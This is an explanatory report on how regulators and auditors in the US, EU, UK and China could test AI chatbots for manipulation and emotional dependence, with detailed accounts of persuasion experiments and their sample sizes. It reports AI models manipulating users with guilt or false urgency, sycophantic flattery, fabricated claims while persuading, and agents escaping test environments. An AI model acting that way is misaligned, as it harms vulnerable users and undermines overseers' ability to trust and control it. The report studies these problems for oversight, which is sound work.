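Kalkar and colleagues object that American audit laws and bills mostly cover frontier companies, their models and catastrophic risks. A model can pass an audit and still become part of a harmful product. Suppose a small company builds a companion app on a frontier model and instructs it to sound hurt whenever a user says goodbye. An audit of the app could reveal that instruction, but an audit of the model probably would not, because the small company wrote it. Kalkar and colleagues would require the model's developer to give the app's auditor the information needed to investigate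 further.

They also think that frontier companies have too much influence over which harms count. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic put to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The six deaths that the attorneys general cited in 2025 would fall far below that threshold, even if one chatbot had contributed to all of them. Brundage and colleagues found a similar gap in two earlier laws on frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Neither law covers emotional dependence or the other harms that Brundage and colleagues group with it.

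In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued for compulsory testing by comparing frontier models to aircraft, which must pass inspection because a badly designed one can kill many people. He wanted qualified third parties to test for four risks, which did not include manipulation: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

Such a narrow mandate has practical advantages. An auditor can give a model a defined hacking task and see whether it succeeds, whereas auditors of manipulation must first agree on which kinds of influence are unfair. If a failed audit can block a release, a company will challenge any vague standard in court. Legislators may also find it easier to agree on preventing mass death than on how friendly a chatbot should be. Illinois passed a law requiring audits for catastrophic risk, while the broader SB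 813 ended up voluntary. That comparison is weak evidence, though, because BSA objected to a separate state scheme and state-written standards, and the legislature dropped "malign persuasion" along with every other risk on the list.

SB 1119 is evidence that compulsory audits need not be confined to catastrophic risks. The bill requires audits for flattery and emotional reliance, and it passed with OpenAI's support. The mandate is manageable because it is limited to children and companion chatbots, and because it lists specific conduct instead of using a general definition of manipulation. The bill's passage also supports Steinhardt's view that child safety is a political opening for independent evaluation.

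Kalkar and colleagues would also limit audits to certain uses, which lawmakers would choose according to how severe and reversible the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how vulnerable they are. A companion app for lonely adults might well qualify. Under SB 1119, the company behind such an app can avoid the audit by checking ages and turning children away. There would then be no audit to protect a 70-year-old widower who talks to the app every night and finds it hard to stop.

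## The case for testing by public authorities

California's law lets a company avoid an audit by excluding children, and nobody then has to examine how its app affects adult users such as widowers. A public authority with investigative powers could still do so. It can require a company to hand over records and could fine one that refuses, whereas Transluce can only report the refusal if OpenAI declines to show it an evaluation. A public authority also doesn't lose future business by publishing a harsh report, and it is accountable, at least in principle, to the people who use the product.

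*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades the independence of audits of AI agents from 0 to 3. A company that reviews itself gets 0. A separate firm that the company pays, the usual arrangement in outside audits of algorithms, gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the company appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access, as a regulator with legal powers does.

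They also grade the evidence and any technology the auditor shares with the company, and the overall grade is the lowest of the three. An authority that relied on logs the company could have altered would get 1 for evidence and therefore 1 overall. An automated judge built on the same model as the chatbot may also share its flaws. If a shared flaw hid 30 per cent of manipulative replies from every such judge (an invented figure), ten of them would still miss that 30 per cent.

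### Manipulation in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models, which it supervises through its AI Office. Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties concerning "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to frontier models that could significantly affect the EU market. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

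The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" across a large population or among people who make important decisions. This could happen through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Long exchanges, and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, are particular concerns.

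This definition fits a propaganda campaign better than a lonely man's attachment to an app. The Code could still cover dependence, because it lists public mental health among the matters a signatory must consider when looking for further systemic risks. But the company may conclude that dependence on its model is not a systemic risk. If it decides that dependence is one, it has more freedom to set the acceptable level than it has for the four named risks. For those, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, whereas it may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable.

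OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* seems to fall short of the Code because it has no risk tiers for manipulation. OpenAI may be right that nobody yet knows where to draw them, but manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks, and the Code lets companies omit tiers as unsuitable only for other risks.

These duties also do not cover most companion apps. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant to only a few providers, and its chairs assumed between 5 and 15. These would not normally include a small company that builds an app on another developer's model. That developer should consider how others can be expected to use its model, but this is less direct than testing the app.

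### When the Code requires outside evaluators

The Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to assess each systemic risk before putting a model on the market, using both their own tests and those of qualified independent evaluators. Evaluators must have adequate access, which may include the model's chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

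Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Companies may be tempted to rely on this exception for manipulation evaluations, since the Frontier Model Forum already argues that few outside organisations can do rigorous work.

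The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference may be one that has completed the full assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code appeared, provided the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The newer model must meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
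- It scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, for example in the model's propensities or safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggests how a company could meet these conditions with a worse product. A similar model today might flatter its users far more than its predecessor without scoring higher on a test of persuasive capability. Under the Code, this change in propensity would count only if the company knew about it, and in 2025 OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy.

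After release, the signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The signatory may not retaliate against them by legal or technical means, and its disclosure procedure may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These rules provide much of the safe harbour that Klyman, Longpre and colleagues wanted, but they protect only evaluators the company has selected under its published criteria. A parents' group that tested the model by posing as a 13-year-old, without first applying, would still risk losing its accounts.

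The AI Office receives a report on each model before release, with the relevant test results and at least five random samples from each evaluation. Five samples will probably miss a rare behaviour. If 1 per cent of test conversations contain manipulation, five random ones have only about a 5 per cent chance of including any. The office can ask for a much larger sample, which a charity or a university cannot do.

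### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the AI Act applies to AI systems of every size, including small companion apps. It bans subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones if they appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

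An AI companion that keeps a user talking for another twenty minutes by saying it will be lonely probably does not breach the ban. The case would be much stronger if it used the same appeals to keep a severely depressed user from seeing her doctor. The authority would need evidence about the user's decision and the likely harm, but it would not have to prove that the company meant to hurt anyone.

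The EU's newer ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026. National authorities and the AI Office enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum fine for banned manipulation is the same, but manipulation is harder to establish. An inspector who suspects a "nudification" app can look at the images it produces, whereas a transcript rarely shows what a user would otherwise have done.

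### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It usually starts by requesting information, and it can fine a company for a misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It will need somewhere secure to run these tests, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own test environments.

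The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. In one set, it asked developers about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. In another, sent to more than 30 companies, it asked about training data and copyright. In November the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office was still analysing the replies on safety, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that escaped their test environments, and she admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

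Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, which might not start until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information. None of these steps is known to concern manipulation, although the questions about independent evaluations could show whether any outsider has tested for it.

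Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers models still in testing, an issue that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official clarified that the rules do not apply during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. This gap in coverage is probably narrower for manipulation than for hacking, since a chatbot can flatter the public only once people can use it. A trial on real users, such as OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update, would presumably count as use on the market.

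According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has also created channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. An engineer whose team dropped an awkward test of emotional reliance could report it through these channels. By contrast, an assessor working under OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors might have to notify the company before discussing the matter with the AI Office.

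### Britain's AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies human influence as one of its research areas. It has run large experiments on political persuasion. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described a survey of about 2,000 people in the UK. A third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year, and about 4 per cent did so every day.

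The institute also studied an online forum for companion chatbot users during service outages. Some members wrote that they felt anxious or slept badly. People who post about losing their chatbot are not typical users, so their posts cannot show how common these reactions are. But an outage takes the product away from everyone at once, so researchers could use outages to study dependence without a company's help.

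Developers give the institute access to their models by agreement, sometimes before release, but it cannot compel them to. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter remark that the institute "does not even have regulation to enforce". This hardly matters for surveys and experiments with volunteers. But if the institute wanted to know whether heavy users of ChatGPT had become more isolated over a year, it would need OpenAI's records, and OpenAI could refuse to share them.

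### CAISI and the Federal Trade Commission

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest American equivalent. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. The Commerce Department made it the industry's main government contact for testing. It also told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on demonstrable risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. The only influence mentioned in its remit is malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. That does not include the effects of American chatbots on American users, such as a teenager kept up all night by one.

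The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide information for a study without first opening an enforcement case. In September 2025 it used this power, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, to order seven companies to explain their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm, particularly to children, before and after release.

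These questions directly address Jacob Steinhardt's request for transparency about incentives. But the FTC asked the companies to describe their own tests. A company that had never measured dependence could truthfully say so, and the commission would learn something about the company but little about its users.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates emotional dependence more directly. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, after the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace human contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. Providers had to be able to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene if users showed extreme distress or addiction. They also had to remind users to take a break after two hours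 of continuous use. Companion services could not obstruct users who wanted to leave.

The draft also required providers to carry out a security assessment when they launched a human-like service, made major changes to it, or reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment would cover the users' ages, the time they spent on the service and the handling of people at high risk, and the provider would send the report to the provincial regulator. This is still first-party testing, because the company examines itself. But the thresholds depend on the number of users instead of the power of the model, so a popular companion app built on a modest model would reach them, even though the EU's rules on systemic risk could miss it.

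Detecting dependence in this way intrudes on users' privacy, because the provider must track a user's moods and habits to know that she is becoming too attached. A company that wanted to make her more attached could use the same information.

### Political pressure, staffing and delay

A public authority does not have to keep clients, but its government can change its priorities or discourage it from offending an ally. In 2025, Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes, neither in response to new evidence about users. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States removed "safety" from its institute's name four months later, and the commerce secretary presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation.

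In Europe, some of the pressure comes from Washington. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers on American companies because Europe depends on their technology. The EU also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders. The power to demand access to a model is less useful when another government can stop the company from granting it.

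The AI Office has about 125 staff. In July 2025 the chairs of the Code's safety chapter called for 200 people to implement the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. They cited the British institute as the model for recruitment, which sent staff to California to approach candidates, paid technical experts much more than government normally does, and hired them quickly. Britain has thus attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although its institute has no power to compel those companies. The EU has legal powers but too few people to use them fully. Few of the specialists that Britain and the EU want are likely to be psychologists, although dependence is at least as much a psychological question as an engineering one.

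Delay is a more fundamental problem. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after completing its release, before any regulator could have opened an inquiry. The FTC took nearly four years, from December 2020 to September 2024, to publish the results of an earlier section 6(b) study of social media and video services. A chatbot company might replace its model several times in that period. Delay matters less when rules require testing before every release, since the company must do the testing on its own schedule and the authority can check it later.

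A regulator that acts promptly matters more where injured people cannot easily sue. Four members of the European Parliament have complained of gaps in the law after the EU shelved planned AI liability rules that would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for harm. The Commission replies that the existing rules are "fully fit for purpose". It declined to tell AFP what information companies had given it, so outsiders cannot judge that claim by what the rules have produced.

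### Who decides which persuasion is acceptable

Steinhardt lists governments that want to control their citizens among the actors with a reason to exploit people's cognitive weaknesses. A state that tests for manipulation may also be tempted to treat its critics' arguments as manipulative. China's draft rules both protect users against dependence and ban content that harms national honour or spreads rumours. A companion app that helped a user think through her doubts about the government might therefore break the same rules as one that exploited her loneliness.

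Democratic governments judge political content too. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. It is fair to test models for state propaganda, but CAISI had to decide which narratives counted, and it has no similar mandate to check American models for claims that favour the American government.

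An authority can reduce the danger by judging techniques instead of opinions. A test for invented facts, or for pleading with users who want to leave, works the same way whichever party the chatbot favours. Article 5's requirement of significant harm also helps, because an official cannot ban a message merely for changing people's minds, though the requirement makes breaches difficult to prove. The EU Code defines harmful manipulation more loosely. Someone has to decide when the beliefs of a large population have been distorted, and the company makes that judgement first, in a report that the AI Office reviews largely in confidence.

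## Can persuasion and manipulation be measured?

An auditor who certifies that a chatbot doesn't manipulate people, or an official who fines a company because it does, needs a measurement they can defend. Persuasion is fairly easy to measure. Researchers have some people talk to an AI system, give others something else to do, and compare how far the two groups change their minds. Manipulation is harder to measure, because a changed mind looks much the same whether the system changed it fairly or unfairly.

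### How a persuasion experiment works

The investment experiments that Akbulut and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind follow the usual steps:

1. The researchers recruited adults through online platforms that pay people for small tasks, and told them they were trying out an investment service.
2. Each participant recorded a starting view by dividing an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, both invented.
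3. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot or to a control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is unlikely to come from the kind of person who enjoys consulting a chatbot.
4. The chatbot groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that had hidden instructions to favour one fund. The control group read cards that also favoured one fund.
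5. Everyone divided the $1,000 again. They could then ask to speak to a financial adviser, and could stake a $1 bonus on their chosen strategy.
6. The researchers revealed the deception in a video and a written explanation, and set a quiz to check that participants had understood it.

If the chatbot group moves 12 points towards the favoured fund and the control group moves 3, the measured effect is 9 points, so the result depends on what the control group does. In DeepMind's experiments, the control group read one-sided cards, so the experiments measured how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading. If the control group instead chats about something unrelated, the experiment measures the whole effect of the persuasion, and the result will usually be larger.

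### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues repeated this design in nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. In the policy studies, people could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the health studies, they chose between invented food supplements and could trade their bonus for a trial supply.

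The researchers tested the model, Gemini 3 Pro, under two sets of instructions. With explicit steering, they gave it a covert goal and told it to pursue that goal with manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. With non-explicit steering, they gave it the same kind of goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

Propensity was the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues. The researchers scored only the policy conversations, where propensity was 30.3 per cent with explicit steering and 8.8 per cent without. The 8.8 per cent figure shows that a model with a covert goal may manipulate even when nobody asks it to, but it is not the rate for an ordinary assistant, which has no such goal.

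The researchers measured efficacy as the change in what people believed or did, and reported it as odds ratios. In finance, among participants who began by preferring the other fund, 327 switched under explicit steering and 175 did not, for odds of 1.87. In the control group, 153 switched and 282 did not, for odds of 0.54. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 3.44. The table gives the ratio for explicit steering first, then for non-explicit steering. A ratio of 1 means the chatbot had the same effect as the cards, and bold type marks ratios whose 95 per cent confidence interval excludes 1.

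| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved at least halfway from an existing view to its extreme | **1.46** / **1.39** | **4.76** / **3.53** | 1.04 / **0.73** |
| Switched sides | **2.10** / **1.83** | **3.44** / **3.05** | **1.42** / 0.79 |
| Agreed to a petition or a consultation | **1.34** / **1.25** | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | **1.52** / **1.38** | 1.16 / 1.02 |

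Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results in one domain do not predict results in another. An audit that tested only investment advice would have found the model highly persuasive, while one that tested only health would have found little effect. With non-explicit steering, the health chatbot was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The study's materials may explain part of the gap, however. The health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, persuaded people more than the finance cards, which gave analysts' opinions. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive, perhaps because its safeguards kept it close to its script.

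Results also varied by country. Those from India differed significantly from those from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference. A test run in Britain may therefore be a reasonable guide to results in the United States, but not in India.

The comparison between explicit and non-explicit steering comes closest to isolating manipulation, because both chatbots were trying to persuade. On public policy, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues without significantly changing any outcome. But it had more effect than non-explicit steering in finance and health, so manipulation sometimes adds to persuasion. In finance, 49 per cent of participants moved strongly towards the fund they already favoured, against 42 per cent with non-explicit steering. In health, 55 per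 cent switched supplements, against 41 per cent.

The results for individual cues are equally mixed. Participants were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it cast doubt on their sources of information or maligned a group. But the researchers did not assign these cues at random. The model may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it worked.

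### What makes a model persuasive

Staff at the British AI Security Institute have helped run much larger experiments on political opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and randomly varied its training and rhetorical strategy. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

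Giving the models personal information added only about 0.4 points, although many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. A tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model added 1.6 points. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive, and worked better than storytelling or appeals to the listener's moral values. Training had the largest effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a second model that predicted which of at least 12 replies would shift a participant most. With its help, a small model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older of the two GPT-4o versions.

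These gains in persuasion often came with a loss of accuracy. Across the experiments, 81 per cent of the models' factual claims were accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were 62 per cent accurate when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points. In those conversations, the models made about 22 checkable claims each time, and nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

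These findings make persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation. A model that offers facts and evidence appears to persuade rationally, but if a third of the facts are wrong and its aim is to win, much of its success may depend on deception. Counting false claims can help separate the two, which a persuasion score can't do. The count is one of the more dependable measures available, since the automated fact-checker's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It would still miss a misleading selection of true facts.

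### Tests against expert persuaders

A score of 9 points is easier to interpret alongside a human benchmark. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides one, based on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants discussed a British policy question by text with either a person or a frontier model, without being told which, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

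The models beat random members of the public by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional fundraisers by 5.9 and the debaters by 4.6. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, practise against it and see what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

Speed seems to explain most of the gap. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups, this number tracked persuasiveness closely, and more so than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner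 had lied.

The AI was 4.2 points less persuasive when its messages were shorter and slower, a larger difference than the one between the two versions of GPT-4o. A company could therefore pass a persuasion test with a product that writes brief replies, then allow longer ones after the test.

A separate experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The stakes were small, but the money was real, whereas the funds and campaign groups DeepMind used were fictitious.

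The effects faded over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026 the researchers went back to the participants in their later study, most of them about ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation with an AI thus still had a small effect on opinions after most of a year. Nobody has measured the effect of a conversation every evening, which is closer to how people use companion apps.

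### How many people a test needs

Small effects take large samples to detect. Suppose a regulator wants to detect a difference of 2 points on a 100-point scale, about what remained of the AI's effect after ten months. People's answers vary, and a standard deviation of 25 points is a plausible assumption. The regulator accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and wants an 80 per cent chance of finding a true 2-point difference. The number of people needed in each group, or arm, is then

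*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 2² ≈ 2,450.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance.

Asking for people's opinions beforehand greatly reduces the number of people the test needs. If opinions before and after the conversation correlate at 0.8, the starting opinion accounts for 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the variation in later opinions. The remaining 36 per cent counts as noise, so about 880 people per arm are enough. Hackenburg and colleagues' debater experiment fits this calculation reasonably well. With about 1,000 conversations for the debaters and more for the AI, they measured the gap to within 1.5 points either way.

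The number of participants needed grows quickly because results do not carry over between domains or countries. DeepMind's three domains and three countries make nine combinations, and two arms in each would take about 15,800 people for one model. A company that released six models a year would need 95,000, more than took part in the 2025 political research, which lasted just over five months. Nine tests would also have a 37 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm, and correcting for that would take still more people.

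A regulator could reduce the burden by testing only for larger changes. Detecting the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o would take about 290 people per arm, or 5,200 across the nine combinations, which seems manageable for a major release. A sensible rule might require this smaller test for each one and the full test only when the smaller one detects a change. A series of small increases could still go undetected unless the company also compared each model with a fixed older one.

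Behaviour is harder to test than opinion, because most participants take no action. In DeepMind's policy studies, 14.7 per cent of participants gave money after explicit steering and 12.1 per cent after reading the cards. With about 1,200 people per arm, that difference could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would have taken roughly 2,700 per arm. The result is therefore inconclusive, and a company shouldn't cite it as evidence that its model has no effect on behaviour.

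### Automated substitutes

Tests with simulated users avoid the cost of recruiting people. In one of OpenAI's tests, for example, the model being tested plays a con artist and tries to persuade another model to donate money. Companies can run such tests overnight on every version of a model.

Different tests of persuasion rank the same models differently. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published methods to a common set-up and ran them on the same 15 models. Seven different models came first on at least one method. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight methods that gave stable results, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Disagreement this strong means that the methods can't all be measuring the same thing. Even agreement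 would not have proved that they measure persuasion, since they could share a flaw.

Refusals explain part of the disagreement. A model that refuses to play a con artist scores zero, just like a model that tries and fails. When the researchers excluded refusals, agreement improved, though not by much. Counting refusals as zero shows how the model behaves as the company sells it, while excluding them shows what it could do if someone got round its safeguards. A company that reports a single low score should have to say whether that score includes refusals.

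Agreement between methods also depended on the task. Methods that test honest argument agreed moderately with one another and mostly favoured the more capable models, while methods that test manipulation agreed neither with those nor with each other. Dementaviciute and colleagues treat this pattern as tentative because it rests on eight methods. However, they also cite an earlier study by Zaman and colleagues of six models in six settings, which found almost no relation between how often a model manipulated in one setting and how often it did so in another. If this holds generally, no single score can describe a model's propensity to manipulate.

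Simulated users are another source of error. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that language models playing participants produced statistically significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant with real people. An auditor who relied on them could wrongly conclude that a harmless product is harmful. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that a plain language model playing the target was persuaded too easily by a naive persuader, while a simulation with an explicit model of a person's beliefs changed its beliefs less. The choice between the two also changed how frontier models ranked.

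DeepMind's own simulations produced manipulative cues in 64.5 per cent of replies with explicit steering, about twice the rate with real participants. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to simulated people behaving differently, though they could also push the model harder when no human would read the result. Unlike the human studies, the simulations included a case in which the model's task was to help someone reach a decision. Cues appeared in 1.9 per cent of those replies, which is probably the closest figure to the model's ordinary propensity.

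On this evidence, automated tests are useful for spotting a change between two versions of the same model and for deciding where to spend money on human participants, but they are too unreliable to justify a certificate or a fine.

### What a regulator could conclude

Suppose that in a regulator's experiment, a new model told to persuade British adults on policy questions shifts their views 3 points further than its predecessor did and makes more false claims. The regulator could fairly conclude that the new model is more capable of persuading people and that its arguments are less trustworthy. It could ask the company why, and require safeguards against political misuse before release.

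Such experiments cannot show that the model manipulates its ordinary users, because the experimenters supplied the goal. Nor can they establish the significant harm that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act requires, since the participants lost nothing that mattered. The participants were also adults who had agreed to take part and were paid for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would otherwise sit through a long, fact-filled political argument, and King cautions that DeepMind's laboratory results do not necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory. The experiments could also understate the effect on people they did not include, such as a lonely teenager who trusts her chatbot.

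Experiments could also help companies define the capability tiers that the EU's Code of Practice requires for manipulation, including one the model has not yet reached. The models tested in 2026 are already "more persuasive than expert humans in text", so that could no longer serve as the unreached tier. A tier might instead specify an effect that lasts a year, or one that changes a costly decision.

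Outsiders can check only some of this work. Hackenburg and colleagues published the data and code from their 2026 study but just 24 transcripts. The AI Security Institute does not share the rest because they contain personal details and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model, as the 2025 team had done with its own conversations. The precaution is reasonable, but it prevents anyone else from counting the appeals to guilt in the full set of conversations.

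### Studies that would settle the open questions

The easier question to settle is whether manipulation works better than honest argument. Researchers could give two chatbots the same goal, facts and message length, but have only one add guilt or false urgency, at randomly chosen points. Because participants would be exposed to each cue at random, their resistance could no longer explain the result. About 880 people per arm would be enough to detect a 2-point difference in one domain.

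Researchers could also test whether automated methods can stand in for people. They could run ten models through the same experiment with human participants, then check which methods rank the models in the same order as the human results. With a shared control group, the experiment would need about 9,700 people for one domain in one country. It would be worth the cost if even one cheap method proved reliable there, since companies could then use it on every release.

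The hardest question is whether manipulation harms people in ordinary use. Researchers can't ethically add manipulation to find out, but they could try to remove it. Several thousand existing users would agree to a six-month trial, and a random half would receive a version trained to avoid manipulative cues. The researchers would record decisions the users were making anyway, such as those about savings, insurance or medical treatment. Later they would show the users the full facts and ask whether they would decide the same way again. If users of the ordinary version regretted more of their decisions, that would be strong evidence of harm. If the two groups did equally well, the company would have a much better defence than a low score on a benchmark.

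A university could try to run this trial with its own app, but its volunteers might not behave like the product's real users. The developer could run the trial on the product itself, since it already compares versions on its customers before a release. Outsiders would need the developer to supply the altered model and let them follow the users, or they would need a public authority with the power to require this.

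## Can emotional dependence and harm in long conversations be measured?

A persuasion experiment can take ten minutes, because one conversation is enough to shift someone's opinion. Emotional dependence builds over weeks or months, so testers who want to observe it forming must follow people for that long, and many participants will drop out.

People also decide for themselves how much they use a chatbot. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Researchers can't randomly assign volunteers to become attached to a chatbot in order to find out which happened.

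Severe harm is rare as well. According to OpenAI figures in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.35 million people among 900 million users, but a trial with 600 participants would include only about one such person on average. Researchers would need about 31,000 people in each group to show that a safer version had halved the rate, with the same error risks as in the persuasion calculations.

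It is also unclear what to measure. Studies usually measure loneliness, but it can fall while dependence grows. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Liu and colleagues on "satisfied dependents", companion chatbot users who report less loneliness and more problematic use. In a study that measured only loneliness, these users would count as successes.

### Transluce's simulated users

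Simulated users let testers check how a chatbot responds in a crisis without putting a real person through one. Human testers can also pose as users, as they did with 13-year-old personas for Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, but they work slowly. On 31 August 2026, Transluce published an evaluation based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations. It covered 77 variants of models released since May 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

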